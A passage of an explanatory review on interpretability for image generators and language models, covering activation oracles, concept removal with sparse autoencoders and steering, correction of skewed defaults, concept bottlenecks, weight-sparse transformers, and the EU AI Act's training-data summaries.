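A researcher could list a dozen colours and compare their probabilities for the letter A. Agreement between samples is weaker evidence here than for secret words, because it can't expose a consistent bias. An oracle biased towards black for every letter will answer "black" in twenty samples out of twenty. Exchanging activations between runs of the same prompt would reveal the bias.

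Training without written answers doesn't remove the problem either. A natural language autoencoder has one model describe an activation in words and a second model reconstruct the activation from the description. The first model gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four such systems that Anthropic had released. In each, the source text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions. Yet a judge given only the descriptions could answer questions about properties of the text, such as its topic, with 79% to 86% accuracy.

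A description can identify what a text is about and still get the details wrong. When one text gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart, the description recognised that the passage was about someone's real name but invented several wrong ones. A false detail can still help the second model if it points in roughly the right direction, and the reward doesn't penalise it for being false. When Lek and colleagues trained three systems of their own, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved.

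Oracles can also fail to report a concept that is present. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that could no longer name a concept after further training on it. A simple probe could still find the concept inside the oracle, which usually gave its wrong answer with high confidence. An oracle's failure to mention green at step 6 is therefore weak evidence that the colour is still undetermined in the generator.

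## Using the readings to build more transparent systems

A developer who has found a direction for green in a model's activations could use it to stop the model from making letters green. Adding the word "black" to the prompt would probably work too. Reading activations is therefore worth the effort only if it achieves something that a simpler method can't. The best evidence on whether it does comes from research on removing concepts, where researchers have compared many methods on the same tasks.

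### Removing a concept

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, removed artistic styles and objects from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained one SAE for styles and one for objects, each on the activations of a single U-Net block at all 50 denoising steps. To find the directions that belong to a concept, their program compares runs with and without it:

score(i) = μᵢ / Σⱼ μⱼ − μᵢ′ / Σⱼ μⱼ′

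Here μᵢ is the average activation of direction i in runs with the concept, and μᵢ′ is its average in the other runs. A direction that accounts for 5% of all activation on cartoons and 1% elsewhere scores 0.04. The program selects only the highest-scoring directions, about two per object on average.

If a selected direction is more active than usual during generation, the program replaces its activation f with γ · μᵢ · f, where γ is a negative number. With γ = −1, an average μᵢ of 2 and an activation f of 3, the new value is −6. This pushes the picture away from the concept, which is a stronger intervention than setting the activation to zero.

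Cywiński and Deja tested this on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. The benchmark measures how often a classifier no longer recognises the removed concept and how often it still recognises everything else. For styles, SAeUron averaged 97.9%, compared with 91.2% for the best rival. For objects, it averaged 83.7%, compared with 94.3% for SalUn, which retrains selected weights. Removing an object also damaged the styles, which the classifier then recognised only 76.8% of the time. The removal score is also flawed, because a ruined picture counts as a successful removal.

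The method makes generation about 10% slower, but it lets a developer check what the selected directions respond to before removing anything. The directions for butterflies, for example, were active on the butterfly itself, whatever the style of the picture. *SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that an SAE trained without labels may still spread one concept over several directions, and adds labels to the training to prevent this.

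*CASteer* (2025) does without an SAE. It runs the model on pairs of prompts with and without a concept, and subtracts the average cross-attention outputs to get a direction s of length one. During generation, it changes each output c to

c − 2 · (s · c) · s

but only where s · c is positive. An output with a component of 3 along s then has a component of −3, and everything at right angles to s stays the same.

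On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, more than half of them feet, bellies and armpits. SAeUron, which uses a trained dictionary, reduced the total to 18. CASteer, which uses a subtraction of averages, reduced it to 7, and its pictures for ordinary prompts were also slightly closer to real photographs. CASteer therefore did at least as well without a trained dictionary. However, both totals are small enough for chance to matter, and CASteer changes every cross-attention layer while SAeUron changes one block.

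### What comes back

All of this concerns prompts that name the concept or come close to naming it. The harder case for studying priors is a concept the model adds by default. The prompt "a jockey at the racetrack" doesn't mention a horse, but the picture will usually contain one.

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) used prompts like this to test thirteen removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also checked whether the model could still draw related things, such as a donkey after horses were removed. The table shows four of the methods. UCE rewrites attention weights with a formula, SLD uses the model's own noise estimates to steer each denoising step away from the concept, and STEREO retrains the model against prompts designed to bring the concept back.

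| Method | Object absent when the prompt names it | Object present after an indirect prompt | Related objects still drawn (original model = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 58.7% | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6 |
| SAeUron | 78.4% | 27.6% | 59.0 |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8 |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0 |

SAeUron left almost half of the indirect cases in place. SLD, which doesn't read any internal features, nearly eliminated them and did about the same damage to related objects. The comparison is a little unfair to SAeUron. Its average covers four animals, while the other methods' averages also include castles, which are easier to separate from related objects. Cywiński and Deja had also trained their SAE on a different version of the model.

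None of the thirteen methods removed more than 90% of directly requested objects while keeping the score for related objects above 80. Wang and colleagues explain this by overlap. Let κ be the share of a concept's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy, ε the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the concept, and L the most that this probability can change per unit of change in the activations. Their theorem says that the activations of other concepts must move by an average of at least

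κ · (1 − ε) / L

If dogs and puppies share most of their region, the model can't lose one without disturbing the other. The proof requires a further assumption to get from a share of the target's region to a share of the prompts for other concepts, because puppy prompts could in principle mostly fall outside the shared part.

The measurements support the general idea, though less strongly than the theorem might suggest. With STEREO, the score for related objects fell from 32 for castles (κ estimated at 0.27) to 2 for dogs (0.89). With five more targets and four methods, the average score fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 as the overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The estimate of κ also depends on when it is measured. For castles, it was 0.27 halfway through the run but 0.77 at step 10.

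Removing an object can leave traces of it. Lei and Yao report that the replacement often has the old object's shape, and that removing a green truck left its green in the background.

### Correcting a skewed default

A developer correcting a default usually wants the model to produce it less often, without removing it. Subtracting the green direction from every run would give the letter A another default colour. To get an even split, the developer has to subtract it from only some of the runs, then count the colours again.

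The most direct remedy is to change the training data. If 90% of the training pictures of movers show men, each picture of a woman must count nine times as much as each picture of a man to give the two groups equal weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 10,000 pictures weighted this way carry about as much information as 3,600 equally weighted ones. Repeating the pictures of women also makes the model more likely to memorise them. Teotia and colleagues' results suggest that reweighting would often work, though not for every attribute.

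Rewriting the prompt is much cheaper, and the benchmark by Xu and colleagues shows how it compares with adjusting features. Many of their prompts leave an attribute open, such as the material of a table, so the test is whether an intervention can override the default. On the image generator SANA-Sprint, they measured how much closer the target object came to the requested description, and how much the rest of the picture changed:

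| Intervention | Gain on the target (× 1,000) | Change elsewhere (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 37.9 | 393 |
| Adding the full difference in activations between two runs | 38.8 | 147 |
| Adding the best-performing SAE's direction | 33.4 | 166 |

The last two interventions acted only on the target object, so they changed less of the rest of the picture. This is valuable for editing a picture that somebody already likes, but it matters much less for correcting a default, because nobody has seen the picture the model would otherwise have made.

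Rewriting prompts fails when the model's default is strong enough to override them. Dai and colleagues found that prompts asking Qwen-Image for the opposite of its strongest stereotypes succeeded 54% of the time. At that rate, a service that asked for the opposite in half of its prompts would get it in only about 27% of the pictures. Adjusting activations can help most in these cases, provided that it doesn't create a new skew. In one older method, strengthening a smile also changed the person's hairstyle and apparent gender.

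### Checking a picture before it is finished

An auditor could also monitor each run in progress without changing the model. Cywiński and Deja tried to identify the object in a picture from SAE activations at each denoising step, using a classifier that looks up the five most similar earlier runs. Accuracy was high at most steps with only the two or so directions selected per object. Randomly chosen directions also did far better than guessing, so the result doesn't show that the selected ones are specific to their objects.

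A trained reader such as Yamamoto and colleagues' oracle allows much broader questions. A service might use one to stop forbidden pictures early. Suppose 1% of runs would break a rule, and the reader flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 runs, it flags about 58, of which only 9 would break a rule. Stopping all the flagged runs at step 6 of 28 saves less than 5% of the denoising work, because most runs continue to the end.

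Checking the finished picture with an ordinary classifier avoids much of this problem, since the classifier doesn't have to predict anything. The stronger reason for reading a run early is to learn how a default arises, or to redirect the run while the attribute can still change. Xu and colleagues also flagged nudity with a single SAE direction, but they describe this as a demonstration, not a tested moderation system.

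### Generators with named concepts

All of these methods interpret a model after training. A concept-bottleneck model instead contains a layer whose values represent concepts people chose in advance, such as smiling or hair colour. Everything the generator produces has to pass through this layer, so a user can read or change the concepts.

*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of the idea. The original design trains the whole generator from scratch on labelled pictures. The first alternative inserts a small bottleneck into a finished generator and trains only the bottleneck, using labels from another model. The second, the concept controller, leaves the generator unchanged. It trains a predictor of the concepts, then searches for a small change to the activations that gives the desired prediction.

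| | Original design | Inserted bottleneck | Concept controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful changes of a concept | 25.6% | 47.3% | 51.1% |
| Distance from real pictures (FID, lower is better) | 9.10 | 9.52 | 7.65 |
| Training time for a diffusion model (GPU-hours) | 240 | 29.5 | 8.3 |

The 240 hours include training the generator itself, whereas the other two methods start with one that is already trained. Even so, the controller, which is essentially a probe combined with steering, did best on all three measures. On this evidence, building the concepts into the generator made it neither easier to control nor better at making pictures.

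A success rate of about half also seriously limits how well developers can correct defaults. If a model draws men 90% of the time and a developer tries to change every one to a woman, a success rate of 47.3% still leaves men in 47% of the images. The developer would have to intervene in nearly every run to reach an even split.

A bottleneck also doesn't guarantee that the named concepts cover everything that passes through it. The inserted version has 40 additional numbers with no assigned meaning, because a few facial attributes can't describe a complete picture. A default that nobody listed as a concept, such as a diagonal composition, would pass through these numbers unlabelled.

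### Dictionaries with named concepts

*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) attaches concept names to the directions of an SAE. It studies diffusion models that generate faces, animals and churches without a prompt. Training the SAE, which has 65,536 directions, took about six hours on one graphics card. A linear map W, trained on 1,000 real pictures per concept, then turns the SAE's activations z into a change that adds the concept. *CASL* names the directions with the largest weights in W after that concept.

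The single best direction for smiling distinguished smiling from unsmiling faces with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best sixteen together reached 99%. For youth, the figures were 66% and 86%. The concept of youth is evidently spread over many directions, so no single direction can accurately be called "youth".

He and colleagues also edited pictures using only the best direction for each concept. Their score divides the average change in the target attribute by the average change in all other attributes. Their method scored highest on all five facial attributes they report in detail, but with 32 pictures each, only the lead for smiling (4.5 to 3.4) looks larger than chance. For large noses the score was 1.06, so the edit changed unrelated attributes about as much as the nose.

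The edits show that the activation of an SAE direction is a usable signal for where and how strongly to apply a change learned separately. The paper presents them as evidence that the named directions cause the concepts, but the change added to the network is W · z, restricted to the selected direction, and W had been trained to produce the concept. The SAE's own direction is not part of that change.

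El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, fixed the concepts before training. They listed the concepts in each of about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and gave every concept ten numbers that are the same in every prompt. Training takes 12 minutes and adjusts these numbers and a decoder to reproduce each prompt's vectors. Replacing the numbers for "brown hair" with those for "blond hair" changed the hair colour in every picture they inspected, more than 50 in total, including pictures with combinations of concepts absent from the training prompts. Sometimes other parts of the picture changed too.

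A concept's ten numbers never vary, so the decoder always turns them into the same vector, and the method approximates each prompt by the sum of its concepts' vectors. Ordinary linear regression on a table of the concepts present in each prompt would find the same sums. The dictionary describes the prompt and not the picture, so it has no entry for a colour that the prompt leaves out.

Labels seem to help with image quality. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that steering UnCLIP, which generates images from CLIP vectors, with ordinary SAE directions tended to give noisier images than steering it with an SAE that includes named concepts.

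### Language models with few connections

The most thorough attempt so far to build a readable network used language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

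They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it when everything else was frozen at its average activation. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

The quotation-mark task needs only nine connections. One neuron in the first layer is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. Switching off these connections made the model much worse at the task.

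In a second example, the model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Anyone who knows this can predict that a long list will dilute the average. The model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability that nobody had read. Reading the network therefore exposed a weakness that testing outputs might have missed.

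Gao and colleagues chose the circuits they studied by hand because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run. Making one sparser at a fixed size makes it less capable, and nobody has yet kept such models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The researchers therefore don't expect sparse models to match the best models. They have preliminary results from another approach, in which they train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate between the two. The aim is to use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one.

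*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. The restriction to non-zero weights matters because a zero weight does nothing and needs no explanation, so counting the zeros would make any sparse model look almost completely understood.

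Under Geirhos and colleagues' theorem, an optimised picture is a reliable guide only to very simple units. One response is to make units simpler by design, using sparse weights to limit each neuron's direct inputs. If a unit has only nine connections, a researcher can follow them to work out what it computes, instead of inferring it from the inputs that activate it most. The theorem still applies, because after several layers a neuron's response to the original input can still be complicated. Whether an image generator could work under the same constraint is an open question.

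### When simple baselines win

CASteer's result against SAeUron fits a pattern first documented in language models. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared methods for steering a model towards a concept and for detecting that concept. Prompting was best at steering, directions from a simple difference of averages were among the best at detection, and SAEs were not competitive at either.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it was giving SAE research lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. A linear probe on the raw activations did better than probes that used SAE directions, particularly on kinds of requests not in the training data. This is a serious result because detecting harmful requests is the kind of practical task that was supposed to justify the resources spent on SAEs.

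One reply is that researchers had been choosing the wrong directions. A direction that responds to a concept may not produce it, a distinction that Xu and colleagues take from Arad and colleagues (2025). Choosing directions by their effect on the output made SAEs much better at steering language models. This narrows the gap with other methods, but it doesn't make an SAE preferable to one that needs less compute and works as well.

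A better reply is that in all of these comparisons, the researchers already knew the concept and could write prompts or collect labels for it. A probe or a difference of averages requires those prompts or labels, but an SAE doesn't, which is how the audit by Bohacek and colleagues came across the black shadows under animals. It may be sensible to look for unexpected defaults with an SAE, then build a probe or an averaged direction for any that matter. The SAE would have to be judged by how many real defaults it finds, which most published benchmarks don't measure.

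### Outputs, internals and disclosure

People who can only send prompts to a commercial service cannot use any of these methods. They can still find a default by counting outputs, but they cannot tell whether it comes from the image model or from prompt rewriting, and the provider can change either without notice.

The EU AI Act gives outsiders another source of information by requiring providers of general-purpose AI models, which can include large text-to-image models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers, among other things, the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

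A summary of the training data can reveal things that no number of outputs would, such as whether a developer used a particular collection of photographs. It is a poor guide to a model's defaults, because it might list a stock-photo site but won't give the share of letters on that site that are green. Even knowing the exact dataset leaves much about a model uncertain, since generators trained on the same data can have quite different gaps, as Bohacek and colleagues found.

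Disclosure and counting are more useful together. If an outsider finds that a service draws nearly all movers as men, and the summary names a public dataset, the outsider can check how often movers in that dataset are men. A similar imbalance in both would point to the data, while a large difference would suggest that a later step is responsible. Providers could easily help outsiders check whether prompt rewriting is a cause by returning the rewritten prompt with each picture.
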